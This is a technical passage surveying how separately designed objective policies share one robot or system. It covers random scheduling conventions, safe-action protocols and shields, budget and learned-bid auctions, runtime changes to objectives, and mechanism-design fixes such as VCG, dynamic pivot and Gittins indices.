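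Until the policies agree, the system may visit bad vertices many times. A co-Büchi objective allows this as long as the visits eventually stop, but the designer cannot say when they will.

### A plan for every participant with parity objectives

For parity objectives, a single simple cycle may not be enough. Suppose the coffee robot has to return to both delivery points infinitely often and never pass through a third place. It then has to use both exits of each intermediate position repeatedly, but a simple cycle visits each position only once per lap and always leaves by the same exit.

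Each policy therefore draws a set of plans, one for itself and one for each of the others. A plan assigns one move to every vertex. The policy draws only sets that would meet its own objective if all the policies followed their plans under random scheduling. It then follows its own plan, and draws a new set if another policy makes a move that differs from the plan drawn for it.

A suitable set of policies always exists if some path meets all the objectives. For each objective, Avni and colleagues take the highest-coloured vertex that the path visits infinitely often, then connect these vertices in one loop. Where the loop passes through a vertex more than once, different policies can take different exits. Random turns then keep the system moving around the whole loop.

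To check the plans, a policy must know which policy made each move. With two policies, each can infer this, because any move that differs from its own choice must come from the other. With three or more, the scheduler has to announce which policy has control. The number of possible sets of plans also grows quickly with the number of policies. On a graph with ten vertices and two exits from each, there are 2¹⁰ plans for one policy and 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, sets of plans for five. Many sets may work, but finding one by drawing at random could still take far too long.

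### In what sense the conventions are minimal

Avni and colleagues write that they do not show their conventions to be optimal, so better ones may exist, although the paper's abstract describes the conventions as minimally restrictive. They consider one convention better than another if it allows more policies or needs less information about the turns. They show only that certain simpler solutions fail: unrestricted policies for Büchi objectives, finite memory for co-Büchi objectives and a common simple cycle for parity objectives.

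The convention for co-Büchi objectives seems to provide more information than the policies need. The paper allows each policy to use information about when it had control, but a policy only has to remember the path it drew and compare the executed step with the next step on that path. The two steps are the same when the policy had control, so the scheduler does not have to send it any information.

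### Why safety needs communication

None of these conventions can guarantee safety. Suppose a robot at a hub can move to vertex A or vertex B and then has to return. Policy 1 must keep it out of A, and policy 2 must visit B infinitely often. Going only to B would meet both objectives, but policy 2 alternates between A and B. It still meets its own objective and has finite memory, so it obeys the convention for Büchi objectives. Whatever policy 1 does, policy 2 will almost surely have control at some point when it is due to visit A.

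A single unsafe move cannot be undone, so small risks add up. If each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an unsafe move, about 86 per cent of 2,000-step runs contain at least one. Any possible violation happens within finitely many steps and so has a positive probability. Safety with probability 1 is therefore the same as safety on every possible path.

Avni and colleagues solve the problem by letting the policies communicate at every step:

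1. Before the run, each policy computes its safe region, which contains all vertices from which the system can still meet the policy's objective.
2. At every step, each policy announces which of the next vertices lie in its safe region.
3. The policy in control chooses a vertex that all the policies have announced as safe.

If two policies must both keep a robot off the same wet patch, neither signals that the patch is safe, so the robot never steps on it. In an auction, each policy has a threshold budget of 1 in this situation.

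The protocol also covers safety requirements that follow from other objectives. In the earlier corridor of cells a, b, c and d, the robot can never leave a or d once it enters. Blue must visit a or c infinitely often, and red must visit b or d infinitely often. Blue cannot succeed from d, so it never announces d as safe, and red likewise never announces a. The robot can then only move back and forth between b and c, which meets both objectives. No pair of admissible-winning tenders could achieve this in an auction.

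The protocol works only if the objectives are mutually safety-closed, meaning that whenever the system can still meet each objective separately, it can also meet all of them together. The first example, with the blue and red tenders, lacks this property. From e, the system can move only to f, a red target, or g, a blue target. Both tenders announce e as safe because each can still reach one of its own targets from there. But once the system is at e, the blue tender rejects f and the red tender rejects g, so no move is left.

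Designers who work separately cannot check this condition, because it depends on all the objectives together. The theorem also assumes that each policy meets the rest of its objective on the graph that remains after removing the vertices that are unsafe for any objective, and the conventions require this smaller graph to be strongly connected. A policy whose usual route to the charger crosses the wet patch needs another route. A new safety requirement for one objective can therefore require changes to other policies.

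### Shields

A shield also keeps a system safe by limiting its actions, but it is a separate component. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute the shield from a safety requirement and a rough model of the environment. A preemptive shield gives the policy a list of safe actions before it chooses, while a post-posed shield checks the policy's choice and replaces it if it is unsafe.

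In one example, a water tank holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres per second, the outflow may stop, and each valve setting has to last at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because another 6 litres could then fill the tank. It has to account for later steps because an action that is harmless now may make a later violation unavoidable. The shield blocks only actions that could lead to a violation according to the model, so the guarantee depends on the model being correct.

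The safe-action protocol resembles a preemptive shield, but no single component needs all the safety requirements. Each policy computes its own safe region, so when one objective changes, only that objective's policy has to recompute its region. A single shield for the whole system would have to be recomputed from all the requirements.

A post-posed shield is easier to add to an existing system because it works with a fixed policy that has no information about the shield. However, the shield may replace an unsafe action with any safe one, unless the policy ranks the alternatives. If the policy keeps trying to cross the wet patch to reach the charger, the shield keeps replacing that move, and the robot may never reach the charger even if there is a way around the patch.

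The more recent *Follow the STARs* (Anand, 2025) addresses this problem with shields that can enforce any ω-regular objective on policies that have already been trained, and tests them on a mobile robot. A designer can adjust at runtime how strongly the shields interfere. The shields use strategy templates, which describe sets of policies that meet an objective. Avni and colleagues point out that templates for several objectives can be combined, but that the computation is heavy enough to slow down the system.

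*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Ehlers and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways to shield several agents that act at the same time. One uses a single shield for all agents, and the other uses several shields that each monitor some of them. Both kept the agents safe during learning, but the second worked better with large numbers of agents.

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that shields for several agents can work without communication, but they then have to forbid some safe behaviour. Suppose two robots stand at a narrow doorway, and either can go through if the other waits. If each has its own fixed list of safe actions and both lists include going through, they may collide. One robot must therefore always wait, although it could safely go first. Policies that share one body do not have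 this problem because only one acts at a time, but they have to exchange their lists of safe actions at every step.

### Random turns compared with budget auctions

The table compares random scheduling under the conventions with auctions between robust tenders:

| | Random scheduling | Budget auctions |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Almost sure | Certain |
| Number of objectives | Any | Two, or more if bids are whole coins |
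| Always works if some path meets all the objectives | Yes, for parity objectives on strongly connected graphs | No |
| Most pairs of co-Büchi objectives | Yes | No |
| Safety on strongly connected graphs | Only if policies announce safe actions | Threshold of 1 if any vertex is unsafe |
| Communication at each step | None for Büchi objectives | A bid from each policy |

In a May 2026 paper, Avni and colleagues listed the number of supported objectives as an advantage over auctions, which then worked for only two. Avni and Murra extended auctions to more than two bidders two months later.

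An auction can reliably solve some problems that random scheduling cannot. In the first example with the blue and red tenders, the system can never go back, and only d meets both objectives. The auction reaches d every time. If a fair coin replaces the auction, and blue prefers c to d and red prefers e to b for reasons unrelated to their objectives, the system reaches d only when blue has control at a and red has control at b, which happens in a quarter of runs. Announcing safe actions would raise this to half, because blue could no longer move from b to c, but red could still move from a to e.

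Auctions and fair schedulers also differ in how long a policy may wait to reach its target. In an auction, a hostile rival can make a tender wait longer and longer between visits. Under a fair scheduler, if a policy obeys the convention for Büchi objectives, its chance of reaching its target soon never falls below a fixed minimum, however long the system has been running. But no bound on its wait holds on every run, whereas a tender whose budget exceeds its threshold can guarantee that it reaches a target within some fixed number of steps.

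A random scheduler also cannot respond to urgency. Urgency matters little for a charger that the robot can visit at any time, but it matters for a cat's request, which expires. Shabadi and Mallik's cat feeder did poorly under random control.

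## Adding, removing and reweighting objectives while the system runs

When a new cat asks for food, the robot needs another local policy. Whether its existing policies also have to change depends on the arbitration rule:

| Arbitration rule | An objective arrives | An objective leaves | A weight changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed off-policy values | Learn its values | No change | No change |
| Summed on-policy values | Learn all values again | Learn all values again | Learn all values again |
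| W-learning | Learn its Q-values and all urgency scores | Learn the urgency scores again | Learn the urgency scores again |
| Budget auction | Compute its threshold and divide the budget again | No change | Does not apply |
| Learned bids | Copy a policy, if the objective is of a familiar kind | No change | Train again |
| Random scheduling, Büchi or co-Büchi | Build its policy | No change | Change the scheduler's probabilities |
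| Random scheduling, parity | Rebuild every policy | Rebuild every policy | Change the scheduler's probabilities |

"No change" means only that the other policies need no new computation. The combined behaviour can still get worse.

### Values and scores that go out of date

Off-policy values are easy to maintain because each policy's values are calculated as if that policy will choose every later action, so a designer can add or delete a term in the sum without changing the others. This may be why Dulberg and colleagues' modular agent coped when they fixed one of its four levels halfway through training.

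Adding an objective can create an attractor, a state where the agent gets stuck. Suppose the discount factor is 0.4 and an agent stands one step from each of two goals. Each goal is worth 1, and reaching either one ends the run. Moving to a goal scores 1 and staying put scores 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so the agent moves. If a third goal appears one step away in another direction, staying put scores 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so the agent never moves again.

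On-policy values avoid attractors but depend on what the whole system does. Suppose a corridor has three cells between a goal worth 3 at its left end and a goal worth 1 at its right end. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent goes left from every cell. The policy for the right-hand goal has therefore learned that both directions are worth 0 in the middle cell, because the agent turns back even if it takes a step to the right. If the left-hand goal disappears, these values give the agent no reason to prefer right to left. The policy has to learn that going right from the middle cell is now worth 0.9. An off-policy learner would already have this value.

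In W-learning, a policy can keep its Q-values, but its urgency score measures what it lost to earlier winners. In Humphrys's example with three policies, policy 2 took over from policy 3 with a score of 9, which left policy 1 with a loss of 3. If policy 3's objective is then removed, policy 2 no longer has anything to lose, but it stays in control because the winner's score never changes, and policy 1 keeps losing 3. More experience cannot correct this, so the designer has to reset the scores.

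New rivals cause a different problem, because a policy's score adjusts slowly to the losses they cause. Suppose a policy has lost control 99 times in some state, with an average loss of 0.9, and a new rival then causes it a loss of 90. The score averages all 100 losses, so it rises only to about 1.8. It would take roughly another hundred losses of 90 for the score to reach 45, half the new loss.

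### Dividing the budget again

In a budget auction, replacing one tender leaves the other's strategy intact, but the designer may need to divide the budget differently. The grid example in *Auction-Based Scheduling* shows that a designer can prepare for this by choosing a division that works for several replacements. The blue tender's threshold was always 0.125, and the red tender's was at most 0.75 for the three red targets that worked, so giving blue 0.2 and red 0.8 works for all three.

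Avni and colleagues changed the red target only between runs. If an objective changes during a run, the designer has to compare each tender's budget with its threshold at the current vertex. Their definition of a tender includes only the threshold for the starting vertex, so a company would also have to supply the thresholds for the other vertices, which it has to calculate anyway.

In the earlier graph, a leads to b or e, b leads to c or d, and e leads to f or g. Blue has to reach c, d or g. Red at first has to reach c, d or f, so both thresholds at a are 0.25, and budgets of 0.55 for blue and 0.45 for red are enough. Then c is removed from red's targets. The table compares making this change at a with making it one step later, after red has paid 0.25 to move the system to b.

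| | Change at a | Change at b |
|---|---|---|
| Blue's threshold | 0.25 | 0 |
| New red threshold | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Blue's budget before the change | 0.55 | 0.8 |
| Red's budget before the change | 0.45 | 0.2 |
| Amount to move from blue to red | Between 0.05 and 0.3 | Between 0.3 and 0.8 |

If the system is at a, moving 0.15 from blue to red leaves blue with 0.4 and red with 0.6, which restores both objectives' guarantees. Without the transfer, red might still succeed, because blue would pay it 0.25 for the first move. But a rival that bid nothing at a and 0.5 at b could send the system to c. If the system is already at c when the objective changes, red's new threshold is 1, and no division of the money can restore its guarantee.

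A suitable division of the budget exists whenever the two thresholds at the current vertex sum to less than 1. On a strongly connected graph with two Büchi objectives, both thresholds are 0, so a new tender can take over its predecessor's remaining budget, as long as it is more than 0.

A transfer can also slow the other tender down. In the corridor with a dead end at one end and a target at the other, a tender with a budget of 0.7 at cell A can force the robot to the target within four steps. If a redivision leaves it with 0.67, it is still above its threshold of 2/3 but may need eight steps.

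If a tender was designed for an admissible rival, the designer has to check the rival's new objective as well as the budgets. Avni and colleagues require that every tender admissible for the new objective was also admissible for the old one. Otherwise, the new rival may make moves that were ruled out when the existing tender was designed.

### Why a third bidder is different

If the designer adds a third objective instead of replacing one of the existing two, they have to solve a game between a tender and a coalition of its two rivals. A tender that loses an auction now receives only half of the winner's bid, but its rivals cannot pool their money for a single bid. How much money it needs therefore depends on how its rivals' money is divided between them, as in Avni and Murra's example with 11 coins, so it is no longer enough to compute a third threshold and check that all three sum to less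 than 1.

A designer can avoid a third bidder by giving two of the objectives to the same tender. The two-tender theory covers any ω-regular objective, including visiting both a charger and a gate infinitely often. But the designer has to rebuild this tender whenever either of its objectives changes.

### From eight cats to fourteen

Learned bidding handles new objectives by running more copies of a trained policy. Shabadi and Mallik trained their policies with eight cats, so each policy faced at most seven rivals, and then tested them with up to 14 cats by adding copies of the same policy. They report that the policies continued to perform well. They do not describe increasing the number of cats from eight to 14 during a run.

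The task is harder with 14 cats than with eight. A request lasts for 40 auctions. If all the policies win equally often, each one controls the robot for 25 steps per request with eight cats, but only about 14 steps with 14. Two random cells on the grid are about 20 steps apart, so the robot would presumably miss a larger share of requests with 14 cats. It might still feed more cats in total, because the nearest one would usually be closer.

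Without attention pooling, a policy that takes every cat's position as input has no place for a ninth cat. With pooling, the policy receives a summary that doesn't depend on the order of the cats, so it doesn't have to learn what a "ninth cat" is. Pooling also helped during training. In Shabadi and Mallik's learning curves, the versions without it started to improve much later.

The summary is a weighted average whose weights always add up to 1, so 14 cats produce values in much the same range as eight. This explains why adding cats need not disrupt the policy. But if a second cat with the same deadline joins each of the eight cats on its cell, every weight halves, each pair contributes as much as the single cat did before, and the summary stays exactly the same. The policy therefore can't use the summary to adjust its bid for having twice as many rivals, even if the bid should change.

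A policy that observes only its own cat can run alongside any number of competing policies, which also allows for more cats without pooling.

All 14 objectives in this test are of the same kind. Copies of the policy differ only in their cat's position and remaining time, two inputs that varied throughout training. An objective such as returning to a charger would need different inputs, a different reward and a newly trained policy. The cat policies would then be bidding against a policy whose bids were not part of their training.

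### Policies that newcomers do not disturb

Under random scheduling, a policy for a Büchi objective needs no change when other policies join. The convention in *Decoupled Planning* requires that, after every finite path, the policy's expected time to the next target stays below a fixed limit if it has control from then on. This limit holds whichever policies produced the path, including new ones.

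Adding policies makes each one wait longer, because the scheduler has to share its turns among more of them. If the coffee robot's scheduler picks each policy with equal probability, the chance that a given policy gets the three turns in a row it may need is 1/8 with two policies, 1/27 with three and 1/64 with four.

Policies for co-Büchi objectives also work without information about how many other policies there are. Avni and colleagues describe adding or removing one at runtime as patching the system. Adding a policy can disrupt an existing agreement, though. If the robot has settled at the right-hand delivery point and a new policy accepts only the left-hand one, the old policies detect a conflict and draw new paths. The robot may then pass through bad vertices again before all the policies share a path. When a policy is removed, the others can continue on the path they share.

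With parity objectives, each policy produces a plan for every participant, so it must be built for a specific number of participants. A designer can replace one objective without changing the other policies, but adding an objective requires rebuilding all of them.

In every case, some path must still meet all the objectives. New safety requirements are the most likely to cause trouble, because the system may already be in a state that violates them. For example, if a patch of floor becomes unsafe while the robot is standing on it, the robot violates the new objective before the policy for that objective can act.

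### Changing the weights

The designer can also change an objective's importance without removing it. With random scheduling, an objective becomes more important when its policy gets more turns. If one of the coffee robot's policies gets 80 per cent of the turns, it has a 51 per cent chance of getting the next three, while the other's chance of doing so falls to 0.8 per cent. Both policies still reach their targets almost surely, so the weights affect only the waiting time.

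Changing the weights of summed off-policy values requires no learning, but it can create an attractor. Suppose the agent is next to two goals with weights of 3 and 1, and the discount factor is 0.6. Staying put scores 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 and moving to the first goal scores 3, so the agent moves. If the designer lowers the first weight to 1, staying scores 1.2 and moving scores 1, so the agent stays put. With on-policy values, a new weight may change the joint behaviour, and then every policy has to learn its values again.

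### A factory manager who sets the mix

A person can also adjust the weights of learned bids. In *A Dynamic Multi-objective Scheduling Approach for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hengel, Wagner and Ruskowski (2024) of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) describe a factory scheduler in which machines bid for tasks. Each machine has one bidding policy for saving energy and another for meeting deadlines. For every open task, it calculates

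bid = w_energy · (energy bid) + w_lateness · (lateness bid)

and the machine with the highest bid gets the task, provided that the bid is above a set threshold. The production manager can change the two weights at any time.

The auction is between machines rather than objectives. The two objectives' bids are added, as in the summing of Q-values, so the result can be a compromise that neither policy would have chosen by itself.

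In the simulated factory, four machines processed ten jobs of five tasks each, and faster processing used more energy. Hengel and colleagues compared the mixed bids with a single policy trained on the weighted sum of both rewards, and with simple rules:

| Method | Total energy | Mean lateness |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the least energy | 1,818 | 61.1 |
| Mixed bids, energy weight 1 | 1,918.9 | 66.4 |
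| Mixed bids, energy weight 0.1 | 2,233.9 | 10.5 |
| Single policy, energy weight 0.1 | 2,256.3 | 8 |
| Tasks in random order | 2,248 | 12.8 |
| Mixed bids, energy weight 0 | 2,350 | 5.8 |
| Least slack first | 2,685 | 11.6 |

At the same weights, mixing the bids did about as well as the single policy, which must be retrained for every new set of weights. Hengel and colleagues call the mixed bids' average reward of 0.917 the best, but the single policy's was 0.925. The mixed bids were only slightly better than random order on both measures. They did worse than the simple energy rule on both measures when all the weight was on energy, but clearly beat the least-slack rule when all the weight was on lateness.

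The weights are not easy to interpret. Raising the energy weight from 0 to 0.1 gave about a quarter of the energy savings available from raising it to 1. One reason may be that training does not fix the scale of the bids. When a policy trains alone, its assignments depend only on the order of its bids and on which ones are above the threshold. Doubling every bid's distance from the threshold would not change those assignments, but it would double the policy's influence when its bids are combined with those of other policies. The manager therefore has to try different weights to see what they do.

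To add an objective, the designer trains one more bidding policy and installs it on the machines. Training time and storage grow in proportion to the number of objectives, whereas the single policy's training time grows with the number of weight changes. Hengel and colleagues conclude that separate policies need less training in the long run if weight changes outnumber objectives, but they do not test a third objective. Each policy also learned to bid in a factory where it alone assigned the tasks, so the queues may differ from those it trained on when several policies run together.

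### One policy for every set of weights

A monolithic policy can avoid retraining if it takes the weights as an input. In *From Intents to Actions*, Demirel, Soldati and Wang (2026) of Ericsson use such a policy in a simulated 5G network to set how much data to pack into each radio transmission. Denser packing sends more data if the transmission works, but makes it more likely to fail and need repeating. The two rewards measure the data delivered and the radio resources used.

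For a list of weights ω, the policy's network estimates one Q-value per reward and chooses the action with the largest weighted sum:

ω₁·Q₁(s, a, ω) + ω₂·Q₂(s, a, ω)

Both Q-values here depend on ω, which distinguishes this method from summing the values of two local policies. When the weights change, the network can therefore give the values for the behaviour that the new weights produce. In training, it evaluates each experience under many sets of weights. Its update uses the same next action for both rewards, which avoids wrongly assuming that each objective will get the action that is best for it alone.

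The policy acts in less than a millisecond, and a separate optimiser adjusts the weights once per second. The optimiser is needed because the best weights are not obvious. With nearly all the weight on delivered data, about 60 per cent of transmissions failed. Throughput was highest at a weight of about 0.34, and data per unit of radio spectrum was highest at about 0.5.

Demirel and colleagues tested the system with two services. One needed 99.99 per cent reliability, while the other only had to send as much data as possible. The optimiser set the weight on delivered data to almost 0 for the first and about 0.45 for the second. The first service met its reliability target for 94 per cent of a two-minute simulation. The same network achieved about as much throughput as a policy trained specifically for throughput.

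Another service of this kind would need only its own weights, much as a new cat needs only another copy of an existing policy. The importance of each reward can change, but adding a third reward, such as one for saving energy, would require another output, another weight and retraining the network.

A designer who knows in advance which objectives may appear can include them all in training and give the absent ones a weight of 0. The network then has to learn many more combinations of weights. If each weight is a multiple of 0.1 and the weights add up to 1, there are 11 combinations for two objectives and 19,448 for eight.

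## Where selfish policies fail to coordinate

An auction can produce a low total return even if all bids are honest, up to date and in the same unit, because it compares individual bids and can miss a benefit that several policies share.

Suppose the cat feeder stands in the middle of a corridor with one cat at the left end and three at the right end. It has time to reach only one end before all four requests expire. The policy for the cat on the left has a control gain of 6, and the three policies for the cats on the right have gains of 4 each. If every policy bids in proportion to its gain, the feeder turns left and the system gains 6, although turning right would have gained 12.

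The loss can grow with the size of the group. If there are seven cats on the right, and each has a slightly smaller gain than the cat on the left, the auction yields only about a seventh of the available gain.

Shabadi and Mallik describe their auction as a greedy approximation to the largest total return and concede that it may favour one isolated cat over a group. They suggest a later version could include "group urgencies", for instance through majority voting.

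Majority voting would send the robot right by three votes to one, regardless of the gains. If the cat on the left had a gain of 20, the system would earn 12 instead of 20. Votes can also split between equally short routes. If three cats sit up and to the right of the robot, one policy may vote to go up first and another to go right first. Adding up the gains on each side would account for both the number of cats and the size of each gain, but every policy would then need an incentive to report its gain correctly.

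### Waiting for a neighbour to pay

If the robot turns right, it feeds all three cats there, whichever of their policies wins the auction. Under Winner-Pays, only the winner is charged, so each of the three policies does better if one of the other two wins. They may then bid less than they would gain from the turn, which economists call free riding.

Suppose the cat on the left has a gain of only 3. A single policy on the right could then profit from winning, since its bid would be slightly more than 3 and its gain would be 4. Now suppose the policy on the left always bids its full gain, and each policy on the right either bids just enough to win or bids nothing. If the policies on the right all behave alike, then in equilibrium they must choose at random between these two options.

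With two cats on the right, each policy bids with probability 0.4. If it stays out, it gains 4 whenever the other bids, which is worth 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 on average. If it bids, it gains 4 for certain. It pays the full 3 if the other stays out and half of that on average if they tie, so the expected charge is 3 × (0.6 + 0.4/2) = 2.4. This also leaves 1.6, so neither choice is better. The same calculation for other group sizes gives:

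| Cats on the right | Their total gain | Chance that each policy bids | Chance that the robot turns left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 8 | 40% | 36% |
| 3 | 12 | 23% | 45% |
| 7 | 28 | 9% | 53% |

The more cats there are on the right, the more often the robot goes left, even though the left is worth only 3.

In other equilibria, one policy on the right always bids and the others never do. Copies of the same network could learn such an arrangement because each receives a different cat's position as input. For example, the policy for the nearest cat might be the only one to bid. Shabadi and Mallik do not report whether their policies free-ride or learn an arrangement like this.

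The problem does not show up in Shabadi and Mallik's theorems because control gain is calculated as if the worst possible rival wins. For a cat on the right, that rival is the policy on the left, so a neighbour's win counts as a loss of 4 even though the real loss is zero.

Economists use the term "auctions with externalities" for auctions in which losers care who wins. Philippe Jehiel, Benny Moldovanu and Ennio Stacchetti are known for their work on them. For example, a company bidding for a patent may mainly want to keep it from one particular competitor, but a single bid cannot express that preference.

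Pooling the bids for each side would only partly help. If the policy on the left stands to gain 6 and bids all 6, the three policies on the right can beat it by contributing slightly more than 2 each. But if two of them contribute nothing, the third would have to bid more than 6 to gain 4, so it has no reason to contribute either.

### Charging for the loss to others

The pivot mechanism, the best-known form of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, deals with both problems. It has three steps:

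1. Each policy reports a value for every action.
2. The system carries out the action a* with the largest sum of reported values.
3. Each policy pays the loss that its presence causes the others.

If Q_j(a) is the value that policy j reports for action a, policy i pays

max_b Σ_{j≠i} Q_j(b) − Σ_{j≠i} Q_j(a*)

The first term is the most that the others could have had without policy i, and the second is what they get with it.

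In the original corridor, the sums are 6 for left and 12 for right, so the robot turns right. Removing any one of the three policies that bid for right would still leave a sum of 8 for right. The robot would make the same choice, so every policy's payment is zero.

With only two cats on the right, the sums are 6 for left and 8 for right. If either policy on the right were missing, the robot would turn left, and the remaining policies would get a total of 6 instead of 4. Each policy on the right therefore pays 2 and keeps a net gain of 2. If one of them reported a gain of only 1 to avoid the charge, the sum for right would fall to 5, the robot would turn left, and that policy would lose its gain of 4, so it no longer benefits from free riding.

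The mechanism chooses the same action as summing Q-values would, so it can also find a compromise that no policy would have proposed. Its charges only affect what the policies report. Russell and Zimdars's design needs no charges because each policy reports values estimated by a fixed learning rule and cannot gain by reporting anything else. Charges become useful when policies learn what to report from their own rewards, as Shabadi and Mallik's policies learn their bids. But if a designer already has a comparable value for every action from every policy, adding up the values is simpler than running an auction.

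The charges also don't prevent policies from exaggerating together. Suppose the policies for two cats on the right would each gain 2 if the robot turned right, and the policy for a cat on the left would gain 6 if it turned left. If both policies on the right report 10, the robot turns right. With either report removed, the total for right would still be 10, which is more than 6, so neither policy changes the decision on its own and neither pays. Each gains 2, and the policy on the left loses 6. Neither policy on the right can do better by changing only its own report, so this is an equilibrium, and policies that learn together could end up in it.

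### The pivot mechanism in repeated decisions

A robot's choice now also affects which choices it has later, so a charge based on the current step alone can be too high or too low. Bergemann and Välimäki (2010), in *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism*, extend the charge to long sequences of decisions. Each agent has a private state that changes over time and reports it at every step. A planner then works out the plan with the largest total value for everyone, and also the best plan without each agent. An agent's charge has two parts:

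- **The loss now:** how much more the others would receive at this step under the best plan without the agent.
- **The loss later:** how much better their future prospects would be after that plan's action than after the one actually taken.

Their first example is a facility that can complete one task per step. Suppose three tasks are worth 10, 6 and 4, and the discount factor is 0.9. It is best to complete the most valuable task first. The other two would be worth 6 + 0.9 × 4 = 9.6 without it, but having to wait one more step reduces their value to 0.9 × 9.6 = 8.64. The owner of the first task pays the difference, 0.96. In an auction for a single chance to use the facility, the same owner would pay 6.

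The charge is low because the other tasks only have to wait. If all the tasks expired after two steps, completing the first would leave time for only one of the others, and the charge would rise to 9.6 − 5.4 = 4.2. A policy for a cat would therefore have to pay much more when other requests are about to expire than when they can wait.

Under this mechanism, each agent does best by reporting honestly at every step if the others do too. This is a weaker guarantee than in a single decision, where honesty is best even if the others lie. Bergemann and Välimäki also let agents arrive and leave at random times by giving an absent agent an inactive state in which it values every outcome at zero. This would suit requests that come and go.

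However, the mechanism requires too much for modular policies. With eight cats, the planner has to solve nine planning problems at every step, one with all the cats and eight that each leave out a different cat. The first is the monolithic problem that separate policies were meant to avoid, and the others are nearly as large. The planner must also know how each agent's state can change, and all agents must have the same discount factor and measure value in the same unit.

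*Dynamic Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* (2015) points out that several of the mechanisms for repeated decisions also assume that each agent's value depends only on the chosen actions and its own information. This assumption would fail if the policy for one cat had detected a locked door that also blocks the way to another cat, because the second policy's value would then depend on the first policy's information.

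Another solution is to make each agent's payoff equal to the total for everyone. *The uniqueness of dynamic Groves mechanisms on restricted domains* (2020) identifies this as the team mechanism of the economists Susan Athey and Ilya Segal. For local policies, this would mean training each policy on the total return, as in one of the fishery methods. Each policy would then be rewarded for its neighbours' gains and have no incentive to free-ride. But it would no longer be selfish, and it would need retraining whenever any objective changed.

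Economists also have to consider where the money for a mechanism's payments comes from. According to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), Athey and Segal found an efficient mechanism whose payments balance in every period. Balancing payments matters little for local policies, because their charges are only numbers subtracted from rewards during training.

### When separate priorities give the largest total

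In Bergemann and Välimäki's facility, the planner could give each task a priority equal to its value, independent of the other tasks. The statistician John Gittins proved in the 1970s that separate priorities are enough for a much larger class of problems, in which an agent works on one of several projects at each step. The chosen project yields a reward and may change state, while the others stay unchanged.

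The Gittins index of a project is the highest average reward per step that the agent can get by working on it for a while and then stopping, with both rewards and steps discounted:

index = max over stopping rules T of E[ Σ_{t<T} γᵗ·r_t ] / E[ Σ_{t<T} γᵗ ]

Always working on the project with the highest index gives the largest expected total.

For example, let γ = 0.9. Project A gives a reward of 0 at its first step, 10 at its second and 0 after that. Project B gives 4 at every step. Stopping A after one step gives an average of 0, but stopping after two gives 9/1.9 ≈ 4.74, which is A's index. The index of B is 4. Working on A for two steps and then on B is worth 9 + 0.81 × 40 = 41.4, compared with 40 for working only on B and 41.26 for working on B for one step before switching to A.

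This is the ideal case for modular design. Different companies can calculate the indices separately, as long as they use the same unit of reward and the same discount factor. Adding or removing a project does not change the other projects' indices, and the policies don't need to bid against one another.

Requests that expire violate Gittins's conditions. Suppose a facility has one task worth 10 that can wait and another worth 6 that expires after this step. Their indices are 10 and 6, so the facility does the task worth 10 first and loses the other, for a total of 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the opposite order would have earned 6 + 0.9 × 10 = 15.

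Even without deadlines, a moving robot violates the conditions, because each step changes its distance from every target. Suppose the four cats in the corridor stay where they are and their requests never expire. The robot is five steps from each end, the cat on the left is worth 6, and the three on the right are worth 4 each. If each cat counts as a separate project, the cat on the left has the highest index, since it is as far away as the others but worth more. With γ = 0.9, however, going left first is worth 6.0, while going right first is worth 8.3. A step to the right brings the robot closer to three cats and takes it further from the fourth, so the projects it is not working on also change.

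In a restless bandit problem, projects can change while they wait. Index rules exist for these problems too, but are not optimal in general. If the cats wander, the problem is restless even when the robot is not moving.

### When bidding leads to an efficient outcome

Meir, Kalai and Tennenholtz (2013), in *Bidding Games and Efficient Allocations*, asked whether two selfish bidders can avoid outcomes that are bad for both. As in auction-based scheduling, the bidders' budgets total 1 and the winner of each auction pays the loser. The system moves through a tree of decisions, and each endpoint has a value for each bidder. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no other outcome is better for both.

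One of their examples shows how bidding can go wrong. Each player starts with half the money, and the run has up to three auctions:

1. The first winner either ends the run, with 2 for each player, or continues.
2. The second winner either ends the run, with 5 for each player, or continues.
3. The third winner gets 9 and the loser gets 1.

In one equilibrium, both players bid nothing in the first auction and later end the run, getting 5 each. In another, both bid all their money in the first auction. The winner then has nothing left for later auctions and would get only 1 if the run continued, so it ends the run and both players get 2. Neither player can do better by changing only its own bid. Bidding too much is therefore also a coordination problem, since each player bids everything only because the other does.

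Meir and colleagues focus on the equilibrium with the lowest bids. They consider it the most natural, because players want to keep money for later. It becomes the only equilibrium if the price rises in small steps and the losing player can accept each new price. When every decision has only two options and bids can be fine enough, they prove that this equilibrium has three properties:

- The outcome is always Pareto-efficient.
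- A player with more money never does worse.
- Every Pareto-efficient outcome results from some division of the budget.

Taking turns in a fixed or random order does not always work as well as bidding. In a centipede game, two players repeatedly choose whether to stop or continue. Both would do better if the game went on for a long time, but each may stop early because it expects the other to stop soon. Meir and colleagues note that this can still happen when turns are random, whereas their bidding equilibrium always reaches one of the last two outcomes, which are efficient.

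With three options, the result fails. In their counterexample, the first player has 0.8 and the second has 0.2. The winner of the first auction can end the run with (1, 8) or (2, 1), where the first number is the first player's value, or continue to a later stage. That stage ends in (10, 7) if the first player still has at least 0.75, and in (0, 9) otherwise. Both players would prefer (10, 7) to (2, 1), but they end up with (2, 1):

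1. To keep 0.75, the first player can bid at most 0.05.
2. The second player could outbid that and end the run with (1, 8), which it prefers to (10, 7).
3. The first player therefore bids 0.2 to make sure of winning. It has only 0.6 left, so continuing would lead to (0, 9), and it chooses (2, 1).

If the second player had started with no money, it would have received 7 instead of 1. A designer can avoid the problem by splitting a choice among many actions into a series of choices between two options. A robot with four possible moves could hold one auction to choose between horizontal and vertical movement, then another to choose the direction.

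The bidding increments must also be very small. Meir and colleagues construct trees ten decisions deep in which, with fewer than 512 coins, some divisions of the budget have no efficient equilibrium.

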